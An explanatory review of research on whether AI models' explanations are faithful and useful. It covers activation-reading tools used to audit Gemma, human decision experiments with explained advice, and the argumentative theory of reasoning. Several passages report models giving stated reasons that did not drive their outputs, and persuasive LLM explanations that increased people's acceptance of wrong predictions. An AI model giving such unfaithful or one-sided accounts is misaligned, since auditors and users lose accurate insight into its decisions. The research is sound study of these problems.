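A model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, might reveal causes that its own explanation leaves out. Karvonen and colleagues tried three tools for reading them. Sparse autoencoders list the patterns active at each word. Natural-language autoencoders write a short description of the activations at a word. Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. An agent, a language model that could call one of these tools up to five times, judged the claims about Gemma 3 27B. The table shows the AUROC for three agents.

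| Information available | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

None of the tools helped any of the agents, and two of the tools clearly made Gemini perform worse. The tools didn't help with Qwen3-8B either, and more tool calls made no difference.

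The agents did take the tools into account. The natural-language autoencoder changed Opus's verdict on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, usually towards "this edit will have no effect". Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so the two effects roughly cancelled out.

In one case, Gemma had to use a streaming service's software, but the prompt didn't make clear which channel the user meant. Gemma filled in "xqc", a name that appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the agent concluded that Gemma had produced the name because xqc is a celebrity. It also concluded that changing the default would not matter, but the change eliminated the behaviour.

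The descriptions often mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 true claims. The same kinds of tools had done well in earlier tests in which researchers trained a model to hide a secret. A planted secret can stand out because it appears in the activations but nowhere in the conversation, whereas the cause of an ordinary mistake is usually in the prompt, among many things that had no effect.

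The agents could not edit the prompt or alter the activations, because that would have been close to running the experiment they were supposed to predict. Tools that intervene in a model could therefore still be useful. Some effects may also be impossible to predict without trying the edit, so it is unclear how much better the agents could have done.

### Why the results disagree

The experiments differ in what they altered and in what the predictor already knew:

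| Experiment | Altered inputs | Information without the explanation | Effect of self-explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Questions written to fit the explanation | Not tested | Unknown |
| Hong and Roth | Seven sets, from language models or recipes | Question and answer | Large for programs, about 2 points for people |
| Mayne and colleagues | Similar real records or matching dilemmas | Question and answer | 4 to 11 points |
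| Karvonen and colleagues | Edits that test a suspected cause | Whole conversation | None before training |

Stronger predictors gain less from explanations. In the experiment with real records, explanations added 11.9 points for Qwen3-32B and 4.8 for Gemini 3 Flash, which judged a smaller sample. The gains still differ after normalising, at 34% and 23%. But predictor strength can't explain the whole disagreement, because untrained self-explanations didn't help even the weaker predictors in the CHIVE experiments.

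The type of task better explains why the results differ. A table has about ten features, and a self-explanation normally discusses several of them, so it has a good chance of covering a change to one or two. An ordinary conversation contains hundreds of details, and an explanation may not mention the one the experimenter edits. Even Mayne and colleagues found much smaller effects outside tables. The normalised gain for Gemma 3 27B was 35% on their main datasets but 3% on a set of written questions about social stereotypes. For Qwen3-32B, it fell from 36% to 9%.

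CHIVE also selects behaviour because it is unexpected. A model that describes the usual reasons for an answer will often be right about ordinary answers, but those reasons are least helpful when the behaviour is odd. The positive result therefore applies best to routine classifications, and the negative result to cases that would make a developer ask for an explanation.

The baseline may also matter, because a separate explanation has less to add when the response already gives reasons. CHIVE's simulators saw the model's whole response, which often contained some of its reasoning, while the predictors in the table experiment saw only an answer.

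### How to choose the altered inputs

An altered input should be close enough to the original for the explanation to apply. In one of Chen's examples, a model justified its answer that a hummingbird weighs more than a pea by comparing their weights, and the altered question was whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the model's answer, a person has to know what weight the model would use for a dollar bill, which the explanation doesn't include. In line with this, Mayne and colleagues found that the normalised gain fell as they allowed more features to change.

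Mayne and colleagues also argue for realistic inputs. An automatic method that changed one feature at a time produced a breast cancer patient in her thirties who had reached menopause at 40 or later. A model's answer about such a patient may be weak evidence of its normal behaviour. Real records avoid this problem, but features that go together in life also change together in those records. Mayne and colleagues don't weigh this disadvantage against the benefit of realism.

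The bank's false sentence about Dana's employment history would often pass a test on real records, because applicants with longer employment also tend to earn more. To expose the error, the tester needs two applicants with the same income but different employment histories. Some pairs of real records will differ in only one feature like this, but a tester who wants to check a particular reason should look for such pairs deliberately.

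The tester should also include changes that the explanation doesn't mention. In an example from CHIVE, Qwen3-8B had to choose two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first on the list, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. When CHIVE moved the show to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. A test that replaced the show with a less popular one would have missed the effect of its position.

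Finally, the altered inputs should include enough cases where the model's answer changes and enough where it stays the same. Mayne and colleagues balanced the correct answers in their tables, but the model's own answers may still be unbalanced. Scoring the two kinds of case separately would show whether an explanation helps predict changes or merely discourages predictors from expecting them.

### Faithfulness or useful information

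Mayne and colleagues start from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behavior on related inputs. This is reasonable if the observer can understand the explanation. But they also treat better predictions as a sign of faithfulness, which doesn't follow. The false sentence about Dana's employment could improve predictions, and outsiders' explanations improved them almost as much as the models' own. Hong and Roth are more careful and explicitly do not claim that the explanations they tested were faithful.

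The small advantage of self-explanations is better evidence, because both explanations accompanied the same answer and only their authors differed. But a model could have this advantage without observing its own calculation. The same training that leads GPT-5.2 to give weight to an employee's tenure could also lead it to mention tenure when asked for a reason. Its explanation would then correctly describe a general tendency without reporting how it reached this particular answer.

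That difference may not matter to someone who only wants to know what the model will do next, but it matters to an auditor, who needs to know whether the stated reason determined the output in the case at hand. The most useful evidence for the auditor is the model's output on an altered input for which the stated reason and a rival reason lead to opposite predictions. If the outputs repeatedly match the rival prediction, as they did when *Phineas and Ferb* moved down the list, the stated reason explains at most a small part of the model's behavior.

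## Experiments in which people decide with explained advice

A loan officer mainly needs to know whether to follow a model's output, while an auditor needs to know why the model gave it. The apartment-price experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed that people who can predict a model's output don't necessarily know when to follow it. Researchers therefore also run experiments in which people receive a model's prediction as advice and make the final decision themselves. A decision counts as correct if it matches the truth, regardless of the model's prediction.

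### What to compare

A bank might test its loan officers on past applications whose outcomes it knows. One group decides alone, a second sees the model's predictions, and a third sees the predictions with explanations. The behavioural value of the explanations is how much more accurate the third group is than the second. If the bank compared the third group with the first, it would also credit the explanations with any benefit from the predictions themselves.

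Comparing explained advice only with no advice can greatly overstate the effect of the explanations. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge the fat content of meals. People were right 46% of the time alone, 68% with an AI's answers and 74% with its answers and explanations. Explained advice added 28 percentage points, but the explanations accounted for only 6 of them.

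The bank should also measure how accurate the model is on its own. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reviewed earlier experiments in which explained advice had improved people's decisions, and found that the model alone would nearly always have done better than the people it advised. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people scored 51.1% alone and 74.6% with explained advice, while the model scored 87.0%. When the model is this much more accurate than people, anything that makes them follow it more often will raise their accuracy, even if it doesn't help them recognize when the model is wrong.

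### Deference and discrimination

Discrimination is the rate at which people accept a model's correct predictions minus the rate at which they accept its wrong ones. Let p be the share of predictions that are correct, a the acceptance rate for correct predictions and b the acceptance rate for wrong ones. If there are only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong prediction gives the right answer, so:

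accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

discrimination = a − b

The table uses invented acceptance rates for a model that is right about 80% of applicants.

| Officers | Accept correct predictions | Accept wrong predictions | Accuracy | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| See the prediction | 80% | 50% | 0.64 + 0.10 = 0.74 | 0.30 |
| See the prediction and an explanation | 90% | 70% | 0.72 + 0.06 = 0.78 | 0.20 |
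| Accept everything | 100% | 100% | 0.80 + 0.00 = 0.80 | 0.00 |

The explanation raises accuracy by four points, but the officers become worse at telling good advice from bad. Accuracy would rise another two points if they accepted all the advice, and the bank could then follow it without them.

If an explanation raises the acceptance rates for right and wrong predictions by the same amount d, accuracy changes by p × d − (1 − p) × d, or (2p − 1) × d, where p is the share of predictions that are right. For a model that is right 80% of the time, a 10-point rise in both rates adds 6 points to accuracy. For a model that is right half the time, it adds nothing, and for a worse model it lowers accuracy. The same explanation can therefore look helpful or useless depending on what share of wrong predictions the experimenter includes.

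Discrimination is also an incomplete score. Officers who accepted 40% of correct predictions and 10% of wrong ones would also have a discrimination of 0.30, but their accuracy would be only 0.50 because they rejected so much good advice. Researchers should therefore report both acceptance rates. Some acceptance is also coincidence, since a person may reach the same answer as the model independently. Asking for people's own answers before showing the advice would identify these cases, but it also changes how they use the advice. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment in which people decided most accurately when they had to commit to an answer first.

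### Prediction tasks and preferences as substitutes

Decision experiments are expensive, so researchers often ask people to predict the model's output, or to say which explanation they prefer, and assume that the results also apply to decisions. Buçinca and colleagues tested this assumption with photographs of 24 meals. The question for each meal was whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of its nutrients. A simulated AI answered correctly 75% of the time and explained its answers either by showing four other plates it had classed as similar or by listing the main ingredients it had recognised.

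In one online experiment, 183 people learned the true fat content of each meal and used the explanation to predict the AI's answer. In another, 102 people made their own judgments about the meals. Eighteen had no help, 19 saw the AI's answers, and 65 saw the answers with explanations, with one kind of explanation for half of the meals and a second kind for the other half.

| Result | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
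|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of the AI | 64% | 64% |
| Preferred by people predicting the AI | 62% | 38% |
| Preferred by people judging meals | 37% | 63% |
| Correct judgements when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct judgements when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People who predicted the AI's answers preferred similar plates, but people who made the decisions preferred ingredient lists. The decision-makers' preference didn't match their performance, because they caught more of the AI's mistakes with similar plates. Because the task had two possible answers, discrimination can be calculated from the table as 0.78 − 0.37 = 0.41 with similar plates and 0.81 − 0.52 = 0.29 with ingredient lists. Average accuracy would differ much less, at about 74% and 73% for an AI that is right 75% of the time.

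Buçinca and colleagues conclude that prediction tasks may not predict the results of real decisions. Their evidence supports this for preferences and catching mistakes. However, both tasks gave the same result for average accuracy, with no significant difference between the explanations. The prediction task was also unusual because participants saw the explanations while making their predictions, so it didn't test whether they had learned how the AI would answer new cases. The result is a good reason not to choose an explanation by a prediction test alone, but it can't show that every such test is uninformative.

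The 6-point benefit of explanations over unexplained advice is also less certain than its p-value of 0.02 suggests. Only 19 people saw unexplained advice, and the degrees of freedom in the published test imply that it treated about 2,000 answers from 84 people as independent. However, Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and report the same main results.

They suggest that the two tasks differ because people avoid mental effort when they can. People have to study an explanation to predict an AI's answer from it, but they can ignore it when judging a meal. This idea fits a small follow-up in which 11 people judged meals while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the similar plates, as people in the prediction task had. Talking through each decision may have made them study explanations they would otherwise have skimmed. Researchers who ask participants to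 think aloud may therefore overestimate how carefully people read explanations in ordinary use.

### Explanations when people and the model are equally good

Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as an average person, so that each could correct some of the other's mistakes and always following the AI would not be the best strategy. Participants judged whether beer reviews or book reviews were positive or negative, or answered logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. The research included 1,626 people, with about 100 in each group of the main experiments.

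The comparison group saw the AI's answer and its confidence, a percentage that the researchers had adjusted to match how often the AI was right. This test is stricter than comparing with the answer alone, and fairer, because most models can easily supply a confidence score. Other groups also saw explanations. For reviews, LIME or a human expert highlighted the words or phrases that supported the AI's answer. For LSAT questions, one of the researchers wrote short arguments. People learned after every answer whether they had been right. In the review tasks, they earned a bonus for exceeding 90% accuracy, which they couldn't do by copying the AI.

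On all three tasks, people with the AI's advice did better than either people or the AI alone. Explanations brought no measurable further improvement. On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw the highlights from LIME. The published spread of scores suggests a margin of error of about 1.5 points on the difference between the last two results, so these highlights are unlikely to have raised accuracy by even 2 points. Highlights chosen by an expert did no better than those from LIME, so poor explanations can't be the whole reason for the lack of improvement.

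The averages combine two opposite effects. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because they accepted more of its advice in both cases. An adaptive version, which highlighted evidence for two answers when the AI's confidence was low, made people less likely to follow doubtful advice but did not significantly raise their accuracy. Someone who rightly distrusts the AI's answer to an LSAT question still has to find the correct one among the other three.

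Book reviews were partly an exception. When the AI was wrong about them, people who saw the explanation were about 5% more accurate than people who saw only the confidence score. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned to be wary of the AI because most of its mistakes on book reviews were easy to spot. They proposed this after seeing the result, and other differences between the tasks could be responsible, but it suggests that explanations do less harm when people can already recognise the model's errors.

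### What the 2024 meta-analysis counted

One experiment with three tasks can't show what happens in general. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined results from experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They included only experiments that reported the performance of people alone, AI alone and people with AI.

This meta-analysis covers 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers. An effect size is one measured difference, and an experiment that tests three kinds of advice with two measures of performance can supply six of them. The effect sizes are therefore not all independent, and Vaccaro and colleagues used a statistical model that allows for this. Later papers sometimes misstate the size of the meta-analysis. Guo and colleagues, for example, describe it as covering 370 studies, which implies much more independent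 evidence than it contains.

Vaccaro and colleagues measured differences in standard deviations, using Hedges' g. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.23. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust advice about it.

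Whether the AI provided explanations made no significant difference to either comparison. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers should focus less on explanations and more on the type of task and the division of labour. The result fits the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, but it is weaker evidence than it appears because the meta-analysis did not require a group with unexplained advice, so it mostly compares experiments that used explanations with others that didn't. Those experiments also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems, and their results varied widely. Explanations could help in some conditions and harm in others without changing the average, and Vaccaro and colleagues say they had too few studies to detect such combinations of factors.

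### Explanations that make checking cheaper

One such condition may be that the explanation makes the advice easy to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking advice against what they would gain by it. In their experiments, people had to find the exit of a maze with an AI's help. An explanation can mark the route to the suggested exit. In a large maze, checking whether the marked route crosses a wall is much easier than solving the maze, so a wrong answer is easy to catch. In a small maze, people could solve it about as quickly as they could read the explanation. People's acceptance of wrong advice depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to use, and how much money was at stake.

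This partly explains why highlights helped so little with beer reviews. Participants took about 17 seconds to read and judge a review. Highlights could save them a few seconds, but they would still have to read the rest of the review to know whether the highlighted words were representative.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue more generally that explanations help people decide only to the extent that they let people verify that the prediction is correct. Most tasks don't allow such verification, whatever the explanation method. A loan officer can check that Dana's feature scores add up, but no explanation lets the officer verify today that she would default next year.

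The claim is a useful warning, but the word "only" makes it too strong. In the meals experiment, the AI mistook churros with chocolate sauce for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. The similar plates showed fries, so a person could see that something had gone wrong. This gave them a reason to disregard the advice and use their own judgement, even though it didn't verify the AI's answer or reveal how much fat churros contain. People who saw similar plates caught more mistakes than people who saw ingredient lists, but Buçinca and colleagues don't report how many mistakes people caught with no explanation, so it remains uncertain whether similar plates help people catch more mistakes than they would with no explanation.

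Similarly, a loan officer can't verify whether an applicant will repay, but an explanation of the model's prediction can still help. If the explanation cites an income of 4,000 when the application form lists 40,000, the officer should distrust a recommendation to refuse the loan. An explanation can also help without exposing a mistake, for example by showing regular deposits that the officer had overlooked.

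Fok and Weld could reply that the officer has verified the recorded income or the deposits. That would save their claim by broadening it to say that explanations help when they let people check either the prediction itself or a fact that bears on whether it is correct. This version is more plausible and still rules out many explanations. For example, a list of feature weights gives an officer nothing to check unless the officer knows what the weights should be.

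Jacovi and Goldberg's hypothetical system is a counterexample even to the broader version. Its highlights are random but look silly only when it is wrong, so users learn when to distrust it without checking any relevant fact. No ordinary explanation method works like this, but a good confidence score similarly helps users know when to distrust a prediction.

### Learning from outcomes

Users of that hypothetical system would first need to learn that silly highlights go with wrong answers, which they could do only if someone told them which answers were wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, suspected that most experiments had not given people this feedback. They reviewed the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the correct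 answer after each case. The typical experiment lasted one session, with about 30 cases and no practice.

They then compared the performance of people with AI against the better of the two alone, again in standard deviations:

| Advice | Effect sizes | Estimate | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained, with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Explained, without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

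In experiments without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues infer that explanations help mainly when people can use feedback to learn how reliable the AI is.

The idea is reasonable, but these data can't establish it. None of the experiments varied whether people received feedback, so the two rows compare different studies. The positive estimate also comes from only 24 effect sizes, and its interval includes zero. Nor does the measure isolate how much explanations contribute. Bansal and colleagues gave feedback after every answer, and participants who saw explanations outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. But participants who saw only the AI's answer and confidence did equally well. Results like these would count as successes for explanations with feedback even though the explanations had added nothing. A proper test would need four groups, given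 explanations, feedback, both, or neither.

Feedback would also be hard to provide in some settings where explanations matter most. A bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and it never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. A loan officer who wrongly followed the model's advice to refuse Dana would get no sign of the mistake. Training officers on past loans could partly replace this feedback, but only for the kinds of applicants the bank had lent to before.

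### Advice explained by language models

Most of these experiments used highlights, examples or feature scores. A language model can instead write a fluent argument for a prediction. Such an argument is usually one-sided, supporting the model's answer without making a case for the alternative.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested one-sided explanations on 320 people recruited online. Half judged whether students would pass a course, and the other half judged whether people earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a table of facts about each person and a prediction by GPT-4o. One of four groups saw nothing else. The others also saw an explanation that GPT-4o had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style, which appeared word by word to encourage people to read it. Participants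 judged 20 cases and learned the correct answer after each one.

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.44), although the researchers had expected more persuasive explanations to make decisions less accurate. People followed the prediction significantly more often with neutral explanations than with none. This rate seemed to level off or fall as the style became more extreme, perhaps because people found the exaggerated language unconvincing.

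A later, unplanned analysis separated correct predictions from wrong ones. People who saw only the prediction followed it more often when it was correct, so they had some ability to tell the two apart. People who saw explanations followed more predictions of both kinds, and the increase was at least as large for wrong predictions as for correct ones. The earlier experiment by Lukassen and colleagues, which used language models as the decision-makers, also found that texts made them worse at telling correct predictions from wrong ones. The result in people is consistent with that finding but needs a planned test.

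Accuracy could easily have stayed level while people followed more advice. GPT-4o was right on roughly 70% of the cases. If people followed 5 percentage points more of both its correct and its wrong predictions, their accuracy would rise by only (2 × 0.70 − 1) × 5 = 2 points. With 80 people per style and 20 cases each, the margin of error on a difference between two groups is at least 3 points, so the experiment couldn't have detected a 2-point rise. Its results do make large gains from the explanations unlikely.

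Persuasive writing may have other drawbacks. About 30% of people who saw only the prediction outperformed GPT-4o, as did 31% of those with neutral explanations, compared with 23% and 24% for the two persuasive styles, but these differences were not statistically significant. People also took longer to answer after reading the extremely persuasive texts. Newer models may write better explanations than GPT-4o. Marusich and colleagues compared GPT-4o's texts with those of newer models and expect similar results, but they didn't test the newer texts on people.

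Other recent work reportedly also distinguishes between finding an explanation convincing and making good decisions. One 2025 experiment found that people overestimate a language model's accuracy when they read its explanations. Another turned SHAP scores into stories. Most readers found the stories more convincing, and the stories greatly improved their understanding of the model's reasoning, but they did not affect whether people's decisions agreed with the model's.

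The largest recent collection of results seems more favourable to explanations. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and combine experiments on generative AI, which produces text or images. Their October 2026 update covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, and this gain was larger when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002).

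That comparison is with people who had no AI, so it can't show whether the explanation added anything to the AI's answer. If the AI is better at the task than the people it advises, deferring to it more would by itself produce the same pattern, and Vaccaro and colleagues did find larger gains when the AI was better than the people. In experiments that also measured the AI alone, people with AI still scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever was better, the people alone or the AI alone, and the analysis reports no benefit of explanations on this stricter comparison. The researchers call these analyses exploratory and did not correct for the number of factors they examined. Experiments that provide explanations may also differ from the rest in other ways.

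## The argumentative theory of reasoning and its evidence

People often follow advice more when they are given reasons for it, whether or not the advice is right. The argumentative theory is a general account of how people produce and judge reasons. In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), Mercier and Sperber proposed that reasoning evolved mainly for arguing, both to find arguments that will persuade others and to judge the arguments others make. The older view is that reasoning evolved to help individuals reach truer beliefs and better decisions by themselves.

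### Reasoning and intuition

Mercier and Sperber use "inference" for any mental process that produces a new belief or expectation from existing information. Most inference is unconscious. For example, you can see from a friend's face that she is angry without knowing how you can tell. Reasoning is the special case in which you have in mind both a conclusion and a reason for it, such as "she must be angry, because she hasn't answered my messages".

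Reasoning still depends on intuition, because at some point a person just sees that a reason supports a conclusion. Most people find "I think, therefore I am" convincing at once, although philosophers still dispute why it is a good argument. On this view, reasoning isn't a separate, more logical faculty that supervises intuition, so it won't necessarily correct a mistaken first impression.

"Function" here has its biological meaning, an effect of a trait that explains why the trait evolved and persisted. A trait can have several functions, but its design may suit one of them best. For example, people can run on their feet, but the human foot is better adapted to walking. Similarly, people can reason alone, but Mercier and Sperber claim that reasoning is better adapted to argument.

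### Why listeners check what they hear

Communication lasts only if both sides gain from it. Listeners gain information they could not easily get for themselves, and speakers gain influence over what others think and do. Because some speakers would benefit from lying, listeners need what Mercier and Sperber call epistemic vigilance, which involves judging how competent and well-meaning the speaker is and comparing the message with what they already believe. Children start to consider a speaker's competence by age three and learn to distrust ill-intentioned speakers between three and six.

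Vigilant listeners reject some true and useful messages along with false ones. Arguments help them accept more of the true ones. Mercier's 2016 review, *The Argumentative Theory*, gives the example of Sarah, who plans to take subway line A. If Martin only tells her to take line B, she may ignore him. If he adds that line A wasn't working this morning, she will probably change her plans. She still has to believe his report about line A, but she no longer has to trust his judgement about routes.

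### One-sided speakers and strict listeners

If this is what reasoning is for, people should reason differently when they give arguments and when they receive them. A speaker who wants to persuade should look only for arguments for his own position, since arguments against it don't help him. This tendency is called confirmation bias or myside bias. We should also expect him to be lazy, because offering a passable argument and waiting for objections takes less effort than anticipating them all. Suppose Martin tells Sarah they should rent a flat in Brooklyn because it would shorten his commute. She might object that her commute would be longer, that the route would be unpleasant or that she would have to travel at rush hour. Martin saves effort by answering only the objection she raises.

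Listeners should be demanding, so that weak arguments don't mislead them, but also objective, because a listener who rejected every unwelcome argument would learn nothing from other people.

Koriat and colleagues tested the first half of this prediction in 1980 with general knowledge questions, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. People who had to give reasons for their answer after choosing it were as overconfident as people who gave no reasons, while those who had to give reasons against it were much less overconfident. This is probably because people think of supporting reasons without being asked but seldom think of opposing ones.

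For the second half, Mercier and Sperber cite an experiment by Petty and Cacioppo (1979), in which students heard arguments for a compulsory final exam. A strong argument used data showing that graduate schools preferred applicants who had passed such an exam. A weak one relied on the opinion of a graduate student who thought undergraduates should take the exam because graduate students had to. Students whom the exam would affect had a reason to dislike the proposal, but good arguments still influenced them, and the strength of the arguments made much more difference to them than to other students.

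### The selection task, alone and in groups

The best-known evidence comes from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1966. Four cards lie on a table, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show E, K, 4 and 7. The rule is that any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to find out whether the rule is true?

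Only a card with a vowel and an odd number would break the rule.

| Card | What the other side could show | Could it break the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| E | An even or an odd number | Yes, if the number is odd |
| K | Any number | No, the rule doesn't cover consonants |
| 4 | A vowel or a consonant | No, the rule allows both |
| 7 | A vowel or a consonant | Yes, if the letter is a vowel |

The answer is E and 7, but only about 10% of people get it right alone. A common mistake is to choose E and 4, the cards that the rule mentions. People seem to choose them because of the rule's wording, rather than to seek confirmation. If the rule says that a card with a vowel does *not* have an even number, they still choose E and 4, which is now the correct answer. According to Mercier and Sperber, confirmation bias comes afterwards, when people use reasoning to justify the cards they have already picked.

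People do better on the Wason selection task when they want the rule to be false. Dawson and colleagues (2002) used rules that attributed a positive or negative trait to everyone in some group. More than half of the people whose own group was insulted by the rule chose the right cards, compared with under 20% in every other condition. The logic was the same throughout, so lack of ability can't be the main reason people usually fail.

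Groups do better still, with about 80% of those that discussed the task finding the answer in experiments such as Moshman and Geil's (1998). Some groups may succeed because one member solves the task alone and convinces the others, but this can't account for the whole improvement. If each person has a 10% chance of solving it alone, a group of five will include at least one solver only 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41), so many groups must have worked out the answer together. Mercier and Sperber report that this often happens when several members are each partly right and the discussion eliminates the mistakes.

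They also reject the idea that people just defer to the cleverest member. Transcripts show that most people changed their minds only after someone had convinced them that their first answer was wrong. Motivation doesn't explain the result either, since paying people for correct answers doesn't help. In a commentary printed with the paper, Khlentzos and Stevenson suggest instead that discussion helps by giving everyone more information and more possible answers to consider. This explanation is harder to rule out because an argument is itself information, so an experiment that compares discussion with silence can't separate the effect of arguing from the effect of having more information.

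### Judging one's own argument as someone else's

A more direct test of the asymmetry keeps the argument the same and changes only its apparent author. In an experiment by Trouche and colleagues (2016), people rejected their own arguments when the researchers presented them as someone else's. This counts against the view that people give poor arguments because they can't tell that the arguments are poor, since these participants had earlier thought the same arguments good enough to give.

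For the theory to hold, listeners must not only be strict but also accept good arguments more often than bad ones, including good arguments against their own position. Someone who rejected everything other people said would be strict but would learn nothing. Mercier's review cites evidence from problems like this one: a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people working alone say that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. When people read an argument for the right answer to such a problem, those who were very confident in a wrong answer were as likely to change their minds as those who were unsure.

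That is good evidence that people are objective when an argument amounts to a proof, but it doesn't show that they are equally fair about arguments that leave room for doubt.

### When discussion helps

Mercier expects the results of reasoning to depend on how much people exchange arguments and how much their views conflict:

| Situation | Little conflict | More conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking alone | People collect weak reasons for their first answer | The answer with the most easily found reasons wins |
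| Receiving an argument without being able to reply | People think of objections and keep their opinion, or hold it more strongly | People move towards the argument's conclusion |
| Discussing with others | Reasons for the shared opinion pile up unexamined, and views may become more extreme | The best-defended opinion gains influence |

It is well established that discussion helps people solve problems with a provable answer. Groups outperformed individuals among five-year-olds, ten-year-olds, college students, adults in a traditional Maya community, and students in France and Japan. These results partly address Darcia Narvaez's complaint, in her commentary, that psychologists were drawing conclusions about human nature from Western students.

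Discussion also improved results in detecting lies, forecasting events, diagnosing patients and deciding legal cases, but by much less. In the studies that Mercier presents, groups did at most about 1.3 times as well as individuals on these tasks. This fits the theory, because a good argument can't show that a forecast is right in the way it can show the price of the ball in the bat-and-ball problem.

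People who are wrong sometimes win a discussion. Opfer and Sloutsky's commentary describes an experiment on science problems about which children often have misconceptions. The children who were wrong were more confident, and their classmates found them more persuasive than the children who reasoned better. Participants also need some common interest in the right answer, as Mercier acknowledges, or they have no incentive to listen. In *Mercier and Sperber’s Argumentative Theory of Reasoning*, Santibáñez Yáñez (2012) quotes a similar qualification from Mercier and Sperber. They predict that reasoning should work better in a genuine debate, but not that groups will always decide better.

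### Justifying oneself to others

People also give reasons for things they have already done. Mercier and Sperber added a second function to cover this in *The Enigma of Reason* (2017; quoted at length in Dogramaci's *What is the Function of Reasoning?*, 2020). By giving reasons for our actions, we present ourselves as people who follow accepted norms, which protects our reputation. Others use those reasons to decide whom to trust and what to expect. The reasons need not be the real causes of what we did. Mercier and Sperber say people choose them less for psychological accuracy than for their value as justifications.

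Several experiments in the 2011 paper fit this idea. In one, people chose between a heart-shaped chocolate worth 50 cents and a larger one worth $2 in the shape of a cockroach. Most (68%) chose the cockroach, although 54% thought they would enjoy the heart more. Size and price are easier to defend as reasons than disgust at a chocolate's shape. In another, people could give themselves a short, pleasant task and leave a long, hard one to a stranger. Those who did so rated the choice as fairer than people on the receiving end did. The difference disappeared when the researchers kept people's minds busy during the ratings, presumably because they could not think of excuses.

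Dogramaci objects that the second function explains very little. He can't see what anyone gains from hearing reasons that are not the speaker's real motives, and he compares the proposal to saying that we sleep in order to rest. The book suggests a possible answer when it mentions that reasons express commitments. Suppose a manager says she turned down your request for leave because you asked too late. Even if that is untrue, it will be harder for her to refuse your next request if you ask in time. You can therefore learn something about future decisions from a false account of a past one. This works only if people remember the reasons they hear and hold the speaker to them, and showing that such a benefit influenced human evolution would take further evidence.

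### Bias in judging arguments

The claim that people judge arguments objectively is the weakest part of the asymmetry. In an experiment by Lord and colleagues (1979), supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies of whether it deters crime. The studies used almost identical methods but reached opposite conclusions. Each side thought the study that contradicted its view was much more poorly conducted.

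Mercier and Sperber reply that these people already had an opinion and used the task to produce arguments for it rather than to evaluate. They cite findings that people spend longer on arguments whose conclusions they reject and use most of the extra time to look for counterarguments. Mercier gives the same explanation for the backfire effect, the finding that people sometimes hold an opinion more strongly after reading an argument against it. In his view, they judge the argument fairly but then think of objections that nobody is there to answer.

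The reply is plausible, but it could make the claim impossible to refute. If every biased judgement is attributed to producing arguments, evaluation will always look unbiased. A fair test would have to separate production from evaluation in advance, perhaps by asking people for a rating before they have time to think of objections. Mercier lists as an open question whether people's prior beliefs, or their trust in the source, already bias their judgement when they first hear an argument.

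Mercier and Sperber also limit the claim, saying that people can evaluate arguments without bias if they have "no particular axe to grind". Having an opinion to defend may then matter as much as whether a person is giving or receiving an argument. The group experiments show that people will give up their own answer when they see a proof that it is wrong, but the answer was to a four-card puzzle, and few people care as much about such a puzzle as about the death penalty.

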